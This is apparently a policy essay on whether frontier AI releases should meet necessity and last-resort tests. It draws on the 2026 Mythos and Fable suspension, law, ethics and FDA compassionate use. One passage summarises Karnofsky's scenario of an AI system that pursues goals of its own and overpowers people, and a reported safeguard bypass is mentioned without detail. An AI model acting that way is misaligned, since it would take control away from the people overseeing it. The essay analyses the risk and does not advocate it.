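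The ban also put other people at risk. More than a hundred technology and security executives told the government in a letter on 14 June that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many of them worked for companies that wanted the models, so their letter is not neutral evidence. Still, some partners had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and any flaws they did not find stayed unfixed.

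### Partial return, repair and the GPT-5.6 request

On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organisations. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms had been in the programme earlier that month.

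All the approved organisations were American. The European Union had been offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Commerce had now shown that it could approve organisations one at a time, and it gave no public reason why this would not work for a European agency. So the restriction on foreign partners was probably still broader than necessary.

Fable 5 stayed off for everyone, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This is more understandable given that Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, while Fable 5 was a public model that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use. Whether Commerce could have let Fable 5 return on 26 June depends on whether the new classifier was ready by then, and neither side has said when it was ready.

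Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it had promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, but this burden is much lighter than losing the model. The ban would therefore have failed the necessity test if Commerce had kept it any longer.

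The ban may still have been necessary on 12 June, since it may have sped up the repair. An enforceable order to fix the safeguard within a week would have been milder and might have worked just as well. But export control law works by requiring licences, and it is unclear whether Commerce had the power to order a repair. Governments with few legal powers may impose a severe measure because they lack the authority to impose a milder one.

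The administration treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more gently. Before launch, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI launched a limited preview on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress.

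This restriction was milder than the Anthropic ban in almost every way. It lasted less than two weeks, nobody lost a tool they were already using, and approved partners could work with the model throughout. But the government identified no specific fault in GPT-5.6's safeguards. It also requested the restriction rather than ordering it, so there was little for a court to review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. A company might find such a request hard to refuse two weeks after the government had effectively shut down a competitor's models, although Axios' source said OpenAI had begun cooperating before then.

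The least dangerous alternative rule would have required both companies to explain why a more limited release would not be enough, which nobody asked them to do. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, but it did not have to explain what public access would achieve that a wider vetted release could not. OpenAI had planned an open launch and did not have to explain why a limited preview would not have been enough.

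### What the law demands of a regulator

European Union law already applies the least restrictive alternative rule to AI regulators by requiring them to act proportionately. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines what proportionality means when the regulator decides which evaluations to demand.

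On their account, an evaluation is suitable if it gives the regulator enough information about the risk. This depends on whether it is realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Balancing then means checking whether the burden is clearly out of proportion to the information gained.

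Mougan and colleagues try this on three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap but gives the model a lot of help. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. The necessity step eliminates none of them, because each can provide a level of information that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. The regulator therefore has to weigh the information each test provides against its burden. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test, since a model that fails an easy version will probably fail in real conditions, and moving to the more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

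This arrangement protects the developer from pointless tests, but less so as uncertainty grows. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to testing until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate, partly because EU law also includes a precautionary principle. A developer with poor evidence can expect more tests. The regulator still has to justify each one, and a demand for more testing is a much lighter burden than a ban.

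Under American law, a government that wants to stop a release may have to meet a higher standard. Courts presume that prior restraints, which are official bans on speech before it occurs, are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried and failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that for a ban to be justified, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

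The government won a rare victory in 1979, when a federal court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A restraint achieves little once the information is available elsewhere, and Anthropic said something similar about the flaws found with Fable 5.

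The strict standard applies only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. In February 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that code could be protected speech but found that Defense Distributed, the publisher of computer files for 3D-printed guns, had not shown its code to be expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In August Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to reverse this ruling, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that another appeals court protects code that communicates ideas even when the code also performs a function.

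Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme for models as an administrative prior restraint, and to review it more leniently than an outright ban. If the scheme restricts protected speech, it needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal to grant a license. If it targets the content of a model's output, as a rule about instructions for biological weapons might, it must also survive strict scrutiny. A content-neutral scheme does not have to use the least restrictive means.

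The June directive would have fallen well short of the safeguards for licensing. Commerce's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the later letter reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". The head of the export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not carried out a review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. Legion, a legal software company that employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. It is also unclear whether the law covered the case. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user never sees the model's weights or code.

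A licensing law could put burdens on both the company and the government. Under the approval scheme that Mark and Scher discuss, a company must demonstrate safety through testing and analysis before it may release a model, and the government must defend a refusal in court. If the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on the permitted grounds for refusal. If the government may refuse only dangerous models, it has to prove danger, so it cannot block a model whose safety is merely unproven. If it may also refuse because the company's evidence is inadequate, it has to prove only that inadequacy, which is much easier. US drug law allows refusal for inadequate evidence.

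### The argument for reversing the rule

The moral argument for making the developer justify a release has three premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model exposes people to a risk they have not consented to.
2. Exposing people to a risk can wrong them, even if the harm never happens.
3. Whoever exposes others to a risk without their consent must justify doing so.

Lack of consent is the easiest part to establish, because a patient harmed by an attack on a hospital's computers may never have used an AI model. Her elected representatives might consent for her, but many people at risk live in countries whose governments have no say over an American release.

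A developer that sells a tool criminals misuse also exposes the patient to the risk, though the criminals are certainly more to blame. In the same way, a pharmacist who leaves opioids on an open counter exposes the neighbourhood to a risk, although somebody else has to steal them. Developers build safeguards because they foresee misuse, so they can hardly claim that it is not their concern.

Whether risk alone can wrong somebody is more controversial. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour, the chamber is empty and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her. The philosopher John Oberdiek explains this by comparing a risk to a trap laid on one of the paths a person could take. The trap removes a safe option even if the person takes another path. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued against treating risk as a harm in itself.

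The case for a deployment gate doesn't depend on whether imposing a risk is a wrong in itself, separate from any harm that results. When a developer decides on a release, nobody knows whether the harm will happen, so if the developer has a duty not to help cause serious harm, it already has a reason to check beforehand.

The premise that the developer must justify a release needs the most support. There are good reasons to ask the developer for an explanation: it chooses the form of release, profits from it and knows the model best, while the people at risk usually cannot examine the model beforehand. But withholding a model can also harm people. If Mythos could have found the flaw that let criminals into a hospital's systems, the patients there might ask why it was withheld.

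One answer is that imposing a risk on someone is morally different from failing to protect her from one. A developer that releases a dangerous model helps the attacker, while one that waits fails to help the hospital. But a government that bans the release also owes the hospital a justification, because stopping a willing developer from helping is interfering with a rescue.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the distinction between imposing a risk and failing to reduce one. They can still assign the burden according to which mistake would be worse. Let p be the probability that a release would cause a disaster, L the loss from that disaster, and D the loss from needlessly delaying a safe model. If a delay would reveal the danger in time to prevent it, waiting is better when:

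pL > (1 − p)D

If the disaster and the delay would be equally bad, the developer should wait only if disaster is more likely than not. If the disaster would be 1,000 times worse, the developer should wait unless the probability of disaster is below about 0.1%, which few developers could establish with the evaluations of 2026. A consequentialist could therefore also put the burden on the developer when a model could help cause a pandemic. The burden could reasonably fall on whoever wants to stop the release if the model's worst plausible effect is some extra spam.

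The three premises show that a developer must justify a release, but showing that it must choose the least dangerous option takes one more step. Consider a case where giving only vetted users access would uncover the same flaws in hospital software as public access, at a third of the risk. The people who bore the extra risk of public access would get nothing for it, so it would be hard to give them a reason to accept it.

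Public access would bring the developer more customers, so the rule has to say whether revenue counts as part of the aim. If it does, the widest release will nearly always be necessary to achieve that aim. If it never counts, a developer may have to accept ruinous costs for a tiny gain in safety. A workable rule would probably ignore lost profit when the difference in risk is large and consider it when the difference is small, which again requires balancing profit against risk.

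### If every activity imposes some risk

If people may never expose others to risk without consent, almost everything is forbidden, including driving to work, which might kill a pedestrian, and cooking dinner, which might burn down the building. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their 2012 survey of the ethics of risk. Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as a violation. Any cut-off seems arbitrary. Hayenhjelm and Wolff also find it unsatisfactory simply to compare total costs and benefits, because this can leave a few people with most of the danger while others enjoy the gains.

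Nozick thought that a community may prohibit some risky activities but must compensate the people whom the prohibition disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who would probably have driven safely. By analogy, a government that disabled a model as a precaution might owe something to the model's customers. The analogy is imperfect because driving is an ordinary part of many people's lives, while Fable 5 had been available for three days. But Nozick's view puts a burden on whoever restricts a risky activity, even when the restriction is justified.

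The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic can meet this condition because a pedestrian who accepts some danger from other people's cars also benefits from ambulances, deliveries and perhaps her own car.

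Frontier AI meets Hansson's condition less clearly. People who never use a model may benefit from new medicines and safer software, but they do not choose the risks, and developers receive much of the profit directly. Access can also be unequal. Between 26 and 30 June, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 to defend themselves and European ones could not, although criminals with powerful models can attack hospitals in either place. On Hansson's view, a developer could strengthen its case for a risky release by sharing the defensive benefits more widely.

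The least dangerous alternative rule avoids the worst of the paralysis problem because it allows risk when no safer option would work. It would still demand far too much in everyday life, where a commuter who could take the train would have to justify driving. The rule therefore needs a trigger that limits it to unusually dangerous acts. For AI, sensible triggers would be the possibility of very many deaths or of irreversible harm.

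A trigger brings back some of the measurement problems that made necessity tests attractive. But it can be less precise than a full risk threshold because it decides only whether the developer must justify its choice. A regulator could apply it to any model whose developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic already reasons this way when it treats a model as having crossed its lower weapons threshold without being sure that it has.

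### Duties to protect life

Human rights law gives some support to the reversed rule, because it requires states to protect people from one another as well as from officials. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, that a criminal poses a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people. The court added that this duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. Most AI risks would fail the *Osman* test, because nobody can identify in advance who will die if a model is misused.

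A later case, *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), fits better. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people who lived beside it. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court found a violation of the right to life and held that states must have rules for the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. This duty did not depend on the state knowing which residents would die. If releasing a frontier model counts as a dangerous activity, European states may have a duty to regulate it. One way to do so would be a licensing scheme that requires the developer to show that its release is safe enough.

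Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must act against the risk that AI causes human extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability. They derive this duty from the right to life together with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. The weakest part of their argument is its treatment of precaution as a general principle of international law, because, as they acknowledge, lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content.

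All these duties bind states and do not directly require Anthropic or OpenAI to justify anything. They are weakest in the United States, where both companies are based. The country is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) its Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally gives people no right to government protection from private violence. An American developer will therefore have to justify a release to the public only if a statute requires it.

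## Last resort: when other options must have failed first

A statute that required developers to justify their releases could also require them to try safer options first. A last resort rule permits an act only when the reasonable alternatives have failed or would predictably fail. It orders the options in time, whereas the least restrictive and least dangerous alternative rules compare them all at once.

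Suppose criminals have broken into a hospital group's network. Engineers could shut the network down for a week and search it with an older AI model. This plan has a 60% chance of working but would delay treatment for many patients. Or they could get vetted access to a new, unvalidated model that would probably find the intruders within a day. If a week without computers would endanger patients far more than the new model would, vetted access is the least dangerous alternative. It still fails the last-resort test, because the shutdown has a reasonable chance of working and nobody has tried it.

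Now suppose the engineers do shut the network down and the search fails. The developer then publishes the new model's weights so that the hospitals can run it themselves. If the rule forbids any release until every option short of release has failed, the developer has complied. But vetted access would have served the hospitals just as well at much lower risk, so publication fails the least dangerous alternative rule. Whoever writes a last resort rule therefore has to specify which act it restricts. A rule that restricted publication in particular would have required the developer to try vetted access first.

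### Last resort in just war theory

Philosophers have argued about last resort mostly in connection with war. It is a standard condition of just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible. Aloyo's *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* quotes the political theorist Michael Walzer, who observed that a literal version of the condition would rule out every war, because "we can never reach lastness". A government can always send another envoy or give sanctions another month.

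Aloyo distinguishes four versions of the last resort condition. The strict version requires a government to try every peaceful option before going to war, however hopeless. In Syria, sanctions alone were unlikely to stop President Assad's atrocities quickly, and people would have died while other countries waited for the sanctions to work. A version based on necessity allows war only if nothing peaceful could achieve the aim, so a peaceful option with a tiny chance of success may still rule out war. A more lenient version counts only peaceful options with a reasonable chance of success, and gives them a reasonable time to work. The most lenient version also excuses a government from trying a peaceful option that would do more harm than the war.

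Aloyo rejects the first three because they rank options by whether they are violent instead of by how many innocent people they hurt. Sanctions can kill more people than a short war. Trying them first can also make a later war bloodier, since a ruler who sees it coming may arm himself. The most lenient version avoids these results, but Aloyo thinks it repeats what proportionality already requires, and he would drop last resort from the theory.

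He is right that the order should not matter to someone who knows how much harm each option would do. But a developer has to predict those harms, and it may want a particular answer. A developer that says vetted access would be too slow is making a forecast in its own favour, whereas outsiders can check the result if it has run a vetted programme for three months and reached only 12 of 100 hospitals. Requiring a trial makes sense when the trial would do little harm and the forecast is unreliable. Those conditions often hold for a release that a developer can widen in stages, but requiring a trial makes much less sense while criminals are inside a hospital's network.

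### Lazar's definition of necessity

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives the most careful definition of necessity in this literature in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). Lazar starts with the simple view that defensive force is necessary if the defender could not stop the attack by doing less harm. If the defender could save his life by breaking the attacker's leg, he may not kill her.

Lazar first extends this to everyone the defender might hurt. Harm to a bystander counts for more than harm to the attacker, because the bystander has nothing to do with the attack. He then judges the defender by the evidence available to a reasonable person in his position. Shooting the attacker can still be necessary even if a hidden button under the defender's desk would have raised a barrier, as long as he had no way of knowing about it. Without this second change, lethal self-defence would almost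 never be necessary, since a perfectly aimed shot could nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing her.

The simple view also leaves out the chance of success. Suppose the defender has a 50% chance of surviving if he disarms the attacker, which would break her rib, and a 90% chance if he shoots her dead. Under the simple view, he must disarm her, even if doing so gave him only a 10% chance. But a rule that let him insist on the best available chance would be too permissive. If disarming her gave him an 85% chance, he could still kill her for an extra five percentage points.

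Lazar concludes that no fixed threshold will work. The defender has to compare his options in pairs and ask whether the extra harm that one option prevents justifies the extra harm it risks. Let H be the harm an option risks and A the harm it averts, both weighted morally. An option x is necessary only if, for every available option y that risks less harm:

A(x) − A(y) ≥ H(x) − H(y)

In an example from Lazar, one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14. The second fails because it inflicts 5 more units to avert only 4 more.

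Unlike the strict necessity step in proportionality, Lazar's test includes balancing. In the earlier hospital example, public access had a risk of 6 and vetted access a risk of 2, but public access passed the strict test because it reached 95 hospitals instead of 80. It passes Lazar's test only if reaching the 15 extra hospitals is worth at least 4 units of risk, or about 0.27 units per hospital. Somebody still has to put a value on a hospital's safety, but the developer can no longer avoid doing so by pointing out that vetted access reaches fewer hospitals.

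Self-defence has some features that make necessity easier to satisfy and that a model release lacks. A defender can usually see the threat and may give his attacker's interests less weight, whereas the people a release endangers are mostly bystanders. Lazar argues that if a threat may not be real or may be justified, averting it counts for less and necessity is harder to satisfy. A developer that releases a risky model to counter a danger it is only guessing at should therefore face a stricter test.

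The answer can also depend on whether we judge people separately or as a group. In another of Lazar's examples, three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing. The killings may therefore be necessary if we judge each defender separately but unnecessary if we judge them as a group. Two developers are in a similar position if each would delay a release provided the other did too.

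Lazar does not say when evidence counts as available. This is a serious gap for AI, because a developer decides how much evidence to collect. If a week of testing would have revealed a fault, a developer that skipped the testing should not be able to defend the release by saying it did not know about the fault.

### Waiting as an alternative

A developer can compare waiting with its other options. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month, and releasing it today has an expected harm of 100 units. Testing it for three months first would forgo 30 units of benefit but halve the expected harm. Releasing today therefore fails Lazar's test, because compared with waiting it adds 50 units of expected harm for only 30 units of benefit.

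If the monthly benefit is c, waiting is better only when 3c < 50, which means c is below about 16.7. With a monthly benefit of 20 units, the developer should release the model today, provided its total benefits exceed the harm.

The expected harm of 100 might come from a one-in-ten chance that the model has a fault that would do 1,000 units of damage. Testing halves the expected harm if the tests would find the fault half the time and the developer would then repair it. If the developer would release the model regardless of the test results, waiting would lose 30 units and gain nothing.

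After three months, the developer must again decide whether to keep testing. Another round would remove 25 units of expected harm but lose 30 units of benefit through delay, so the developer should stop. If the expected harm had started at 400, it should have waited for three rounds, which would have reduced the harm to 50. This partly answers Walzer, because although there is always another test to run, eventually the delay loses more benefit than the test removes in expected harm. The developer then has to decide whether to release the model at all. If a better model will replace this one in three months, releasing this one can bring only 30 more units of benefit, which does not justify 50 units of expected harm.

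Irreversible harm changes the result. Suppose the developer hosts the model and could prevent 60% of the harm by switching it off when problems first appear. Releasing it today then carries an expected harm of 40. Testing would remove 20 of that at a cost of 30, so the developer should release now. If it published the weights, it could not switch the model off, the expected harm would still be 100, and it should wait. The same model can therefore be ready for a hosted release but not for publication. However, switching off a hosted model prevents little harm if one user can do the damage in an afternoon.

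Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example if patients die because a hospital could not find a flaw in time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares launching an AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He supposes that people alive today can expect 40 more years without such an AI and about 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, because it would cure diseases and ageing. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

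When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because the danger soon falls if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if it is slow. The example above shows the effect of slow progress if we suppose that three months of testing cut the expected harm only from 100 to 90. Waiting would then gain 10 but lose 30.

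His argument is weaker as a guide to releasing today's models. It counts only people alive now, so it leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. A surgical patient also consents to the operation. And a three-month delay to one company's new model would not shorten anyone's life by 1,400 years. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

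### Last resort clauses written for AI

Anthropic (2023) promised in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew its safeguards. Under that policy, a danger was not acceptable in Anthropic's models just because other companies' models posed it too. The exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped. If AI was also useful for defending against that actor, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

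The exception would have let Anthropic train or deploy a model without the usual safeguards, perhaps to help a government defend itself. Anthropic did not have to show that other options had failed, although the exception resembles a last resort clause. Sanctions might have stopped the rogue state, or a model that Anthropic had already validated might have been good enough. Requiring an imminent catastrophe partly makes up for this, because it leaves little time to try alternatives. But imminence is only rough evidence that no alternative remains, since even an imminent danger can have several remedies. The words "such as" also left room for other kinds of emergency, and Anthropic had to consult governments but did not need their agreement.

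The same policy committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keeping its existing models available to its partners during one. These commitments may have been as useful as the wording of the exception, because a company that can afford to wait has less incentive to see its situation as an emergency.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains no equivalent exception. It has little need for one because Anthropic dropped the general promise that the exception had qualified when it rewrote the policy in February. The company now publishes regular reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others.

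Anthropic can therefore go ahead with a risky model even when there is no rogue state or imminent catastrophe, and it doesn't have to consult governments. If its case depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Because this approach weighs benefits against risks and has no last resort requirement, large enough benefits could justify a public release even if limiting access to vetted users would have brought most of them.

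In *Minimality principle*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposes a much narrower rule for a more extreme situation. He considers the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, and assumes that other AGIs would follow and could destroy the world six months later. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents this. Yudkowsky measures a plan's danger by the kind of thinking it requires of the AI rather than by how alarming its physical steps look. Searching for a solution within one field of engineering is safer than searching across every field, so the system should do the broader search rarely, and only with its operators' permission.

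This principle would permit one limited use of a very dangerous system, but it does not support selling access to it. It combines a least dangerous alternative rule with the last resort premise that people could not prevent the disaster without an AGI. Supporters of this approach argue that if people could prevent it without one, they could do so now. If governments could stop the later projects by ordinary means, the principle would no longer permit using the system. It would also be hard to enforce as a rule about releases, because a regulator can check who has access to a model much more easily than what kind of thinking a task will require.

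Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described a broader dilemma in 2022, which he called the deployment problem. The problem is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close others are to deploying their own. He imagined a cautious company about a year away from extremely powerful AI. Its system may pursue goals of its own and overpower people if deployed, but if the company holds back, a less careful developer may deploy something worse.

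Karnofsky wanted the company to first make its system safer, protect it from theft and negotiate with competitors to slow the race. Once the system was safe, the company could use it to repair security flaws and detect dangerous AI elsewhere. If these measures looked inadequate, an international agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, even with cyberattacks or the threat of military force. He could also imagine deploying a system that might cause a catastrophe, if the alternative was letting others deploy theirs. He called this "a true last resort" and wanted a high bar for it, because the decision-maker may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

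Karnofsky's account comes closest to a real last resort rule because it puts the most dangerous deployment after every other option. But Aloyo's objection applies to it. If governments had to threaten war before anyone could deploy a doubtful system, the threat might be more dangerous than the deployment. Karnofsky also assumed that the company and the agency both meant well, and a rule for real companies can't rely on that assumption.

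### Who gets to declare a last resort

Anyone who wants to act can say there was no alternative. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2022) recounts that the people who carried out massacres in Rwanda and Bosnia in the 1990s insisted that these were necessary for their own nations' security. The British and American governments also cited necessity to defend their attacks on German and Japanese civilians in the Second World War. A company that expects to earn billions from a model could easily persuade itself that waiting had failed.

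According to the Mises Review, Walzer allows a government to break the normal rules of war in a "supreme emergency", roughly when its community's existence is at stake. He accepts that people misuse this kind of language, but in a 2004 talk (*Arguing About War*) he replied that no moral language is proof against misuse. Undemocratic states in Eastern Europe called themselves people's democracies, and nobody gave up the word "democracy" because of it. Instead, people have to explain why the false claims are false.

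That is a good reason to keep the concept, but it is still not safe as a rule for AI companies, because outsiders need evidence to expose a false claim and the developer holds most of it. Setting the conditions in advance would help. Before starting a vetted programme, a developer could announce that the programme will have failed if fewer than 60 of 100 hospitals have checked their systems after 90 days. It could not then count disappointing quarterly sales as a failure. Someone outside the company should confirm the result, much as a government official, not a drug company, declares a health emergency.

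Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for some independent review. Outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve their selection. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers publish their comments but cannot block a release. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it, without critics being able to stop it.

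Outside confirmation has weaknesses too. A government under attack may want the model even more than the developer wants to release it, so its agreement would not be independent. Conditions written in advance may not fit the emergency that happens, and a reviewer who needs 30 days may be too slow. A developer can also arrange for an alternative to fail, for instance by assigning two employees to a vetted programme that needs fifty. The reviewer would therefore have to check how hard the developer tried, as well as whether it reached the 60 hospitals.

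## Compassionate use: unproven treatment for patients with no other option

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, has applied something close to a last resort rule for decades. Compassionate use, which US law calls expanded access, is access to an unapproved treatment for seriously ill patients with no satisfactory option. The FDA handled such requests informally until 1987, when it wrote its first explicit rules, according to the notice that introduced the present criteria (Federal Register, 2009).

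Companies normally test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small group of people, phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with another treatment or a placebo in many patients. Expanded access lets a patient take the drug before the FDA has decided that this evidence is good enough, so the drug is much like an unvalidated AI system.

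### The four criteria

The FDA must find that a request meets all four criteria, which are in section 312.305 of its regulations, available online in the government's eCFR.

The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening condition. A condition is serious if it substantially affects daily life and persists or keeps coming back. It is immediately life-threatening if the patient will probably die within months, or will probably die early without prompt treatment.

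Patients qualify only if there is no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy, but they need not have tried everything else. The application must either list the treatments that doctors would ordinarily try first or explain why the unapproved drug is preferable to them. The rule is therefore closer to Aloyo's lenient versions of last resort than to his strict one.

The FDA must weigh the potential benefit against the potential risks and find that the benefit justifies them. If the request is for a single patient, the doctor must also judge that the probable risk from the drug is no greater than that from the disease. Suppose a cancer will almost certainly kill a patient within a year, and the drug has a one-in-five chance of killing her. The drug passes the doctor's comparison. But if it had no realistic chance of slowing the cancer, the FDA would still have to refuse, because there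 would be no benefit to justify the risk.

Finally, supplying the drug must not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval. Many trials give some participants a comparison treatment instead of the new drug. If patients can get the new drug elsewhere, fewer will join, and doctors may never learn whether it works.

The FDA requires more evidence when more people will receive the drug:

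| Who receives the drug | What the FDA requires beyond the four criteria |
|---|---|
| One patient | The doctor's comparison of the two risks, and no other programme through which the patient could get the drug |
| A group of intermediate size | Enough evidence of safety to justify a trial of about the same size, and preliminary evidence that the drug works or plausibly could |
| A large population | A controlled trial under way or all trials complete, a company actively seeking approval, and usually phase 2 or phase 3 data |

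When many doctors submit similar requests, the FDA can ask the company to combine them into a group programme, which requires more evidence. Otherwise a company could provide a drug to hundreds of patients on the evidence required for one. AI developers could similarly require more evidence for public access than for access limited to vetted users, and still more before publishing a model's weights.

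### Who must agree

The manufacturer, the doctor, the patient, an ethics committee and the FDA all have a say in whether a patient gets an investigational drug. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026) states that the agency cannot compel a company to supply its drug. Companies must publish a policy on how they handle requests, but they may refuse any request.

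The ethics committee normally has to approve the treatment before it starts. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise it by telephone. The doctor then has five working days to notify the committee and 15 to send the FDA a written application, according to *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use*, Poddar's slides on the guidance.

The FDA rarely refuses compassionate use requests. In fiscal 2023, the latest year covered by its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, the agency received 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products and allowed 2,362 of them (98.5%). It allowed all 793 emergency requests, but only 48 of the 56 requests for group programmes (86%).

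These figures may understate the effect of the FDA's review, for two reasons. First, weak requests mostly fail earlier, because the company has to agree before the FDA reviews them. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far" (*No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*, 2026). Second, the FDA holds confidential results from other patients who have taken the drug. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a working group on compassionate use at New York University, said that the agency can use these results to demand changes to a treatment plan before approving it. Such a request still counts as allowed in the statistics, even if the review made the treatment much safer.

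A drug company may refuse because it has little of the drug to spare, or because it fears that a patient's death will count against the drug when it applies for approval. That fear seems exaggerated, since the US Government Accountability Office found that harm to expanded access patients had led the FDA to halt only two trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access*. The company also makes no profit by agreeing, because FDA rules generally limit it to recovering its costs.

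An AI developer usually earns money from each new customer and can serve another one cheaply. A regulator that applied the FDA's compassionate use criteria to AI would therefore receive many more weak applications than the FDA does, and would have to refuse more of them. Letting developers charge only enough to cover their running costs until they had validated a model would make them somewhat more cautious about applying.

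### The Right to Try Act

In 2018, Congress created a second route that doesn't require approval from the FDA or an ethics committee. Under the Right to Try Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients*, a patient with a life-threatening disease can take a drug that has completed phase 1 and is still in development. A doctor must certify that the patient has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor to do so. The patient must consent in writing. The manufacturer is largely protected from lawsuits.

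The Act's last-resort test is worded more strictly than the FDA's, because the patient must have "exhausted" the approved options. But only the treating doctor checks this, and the Act doesn't require anyone to weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. A patient who has run out of approved treatments may take a drug with a tiny chance of helping her and a large chance of killing her, if she consents and the company agrees.

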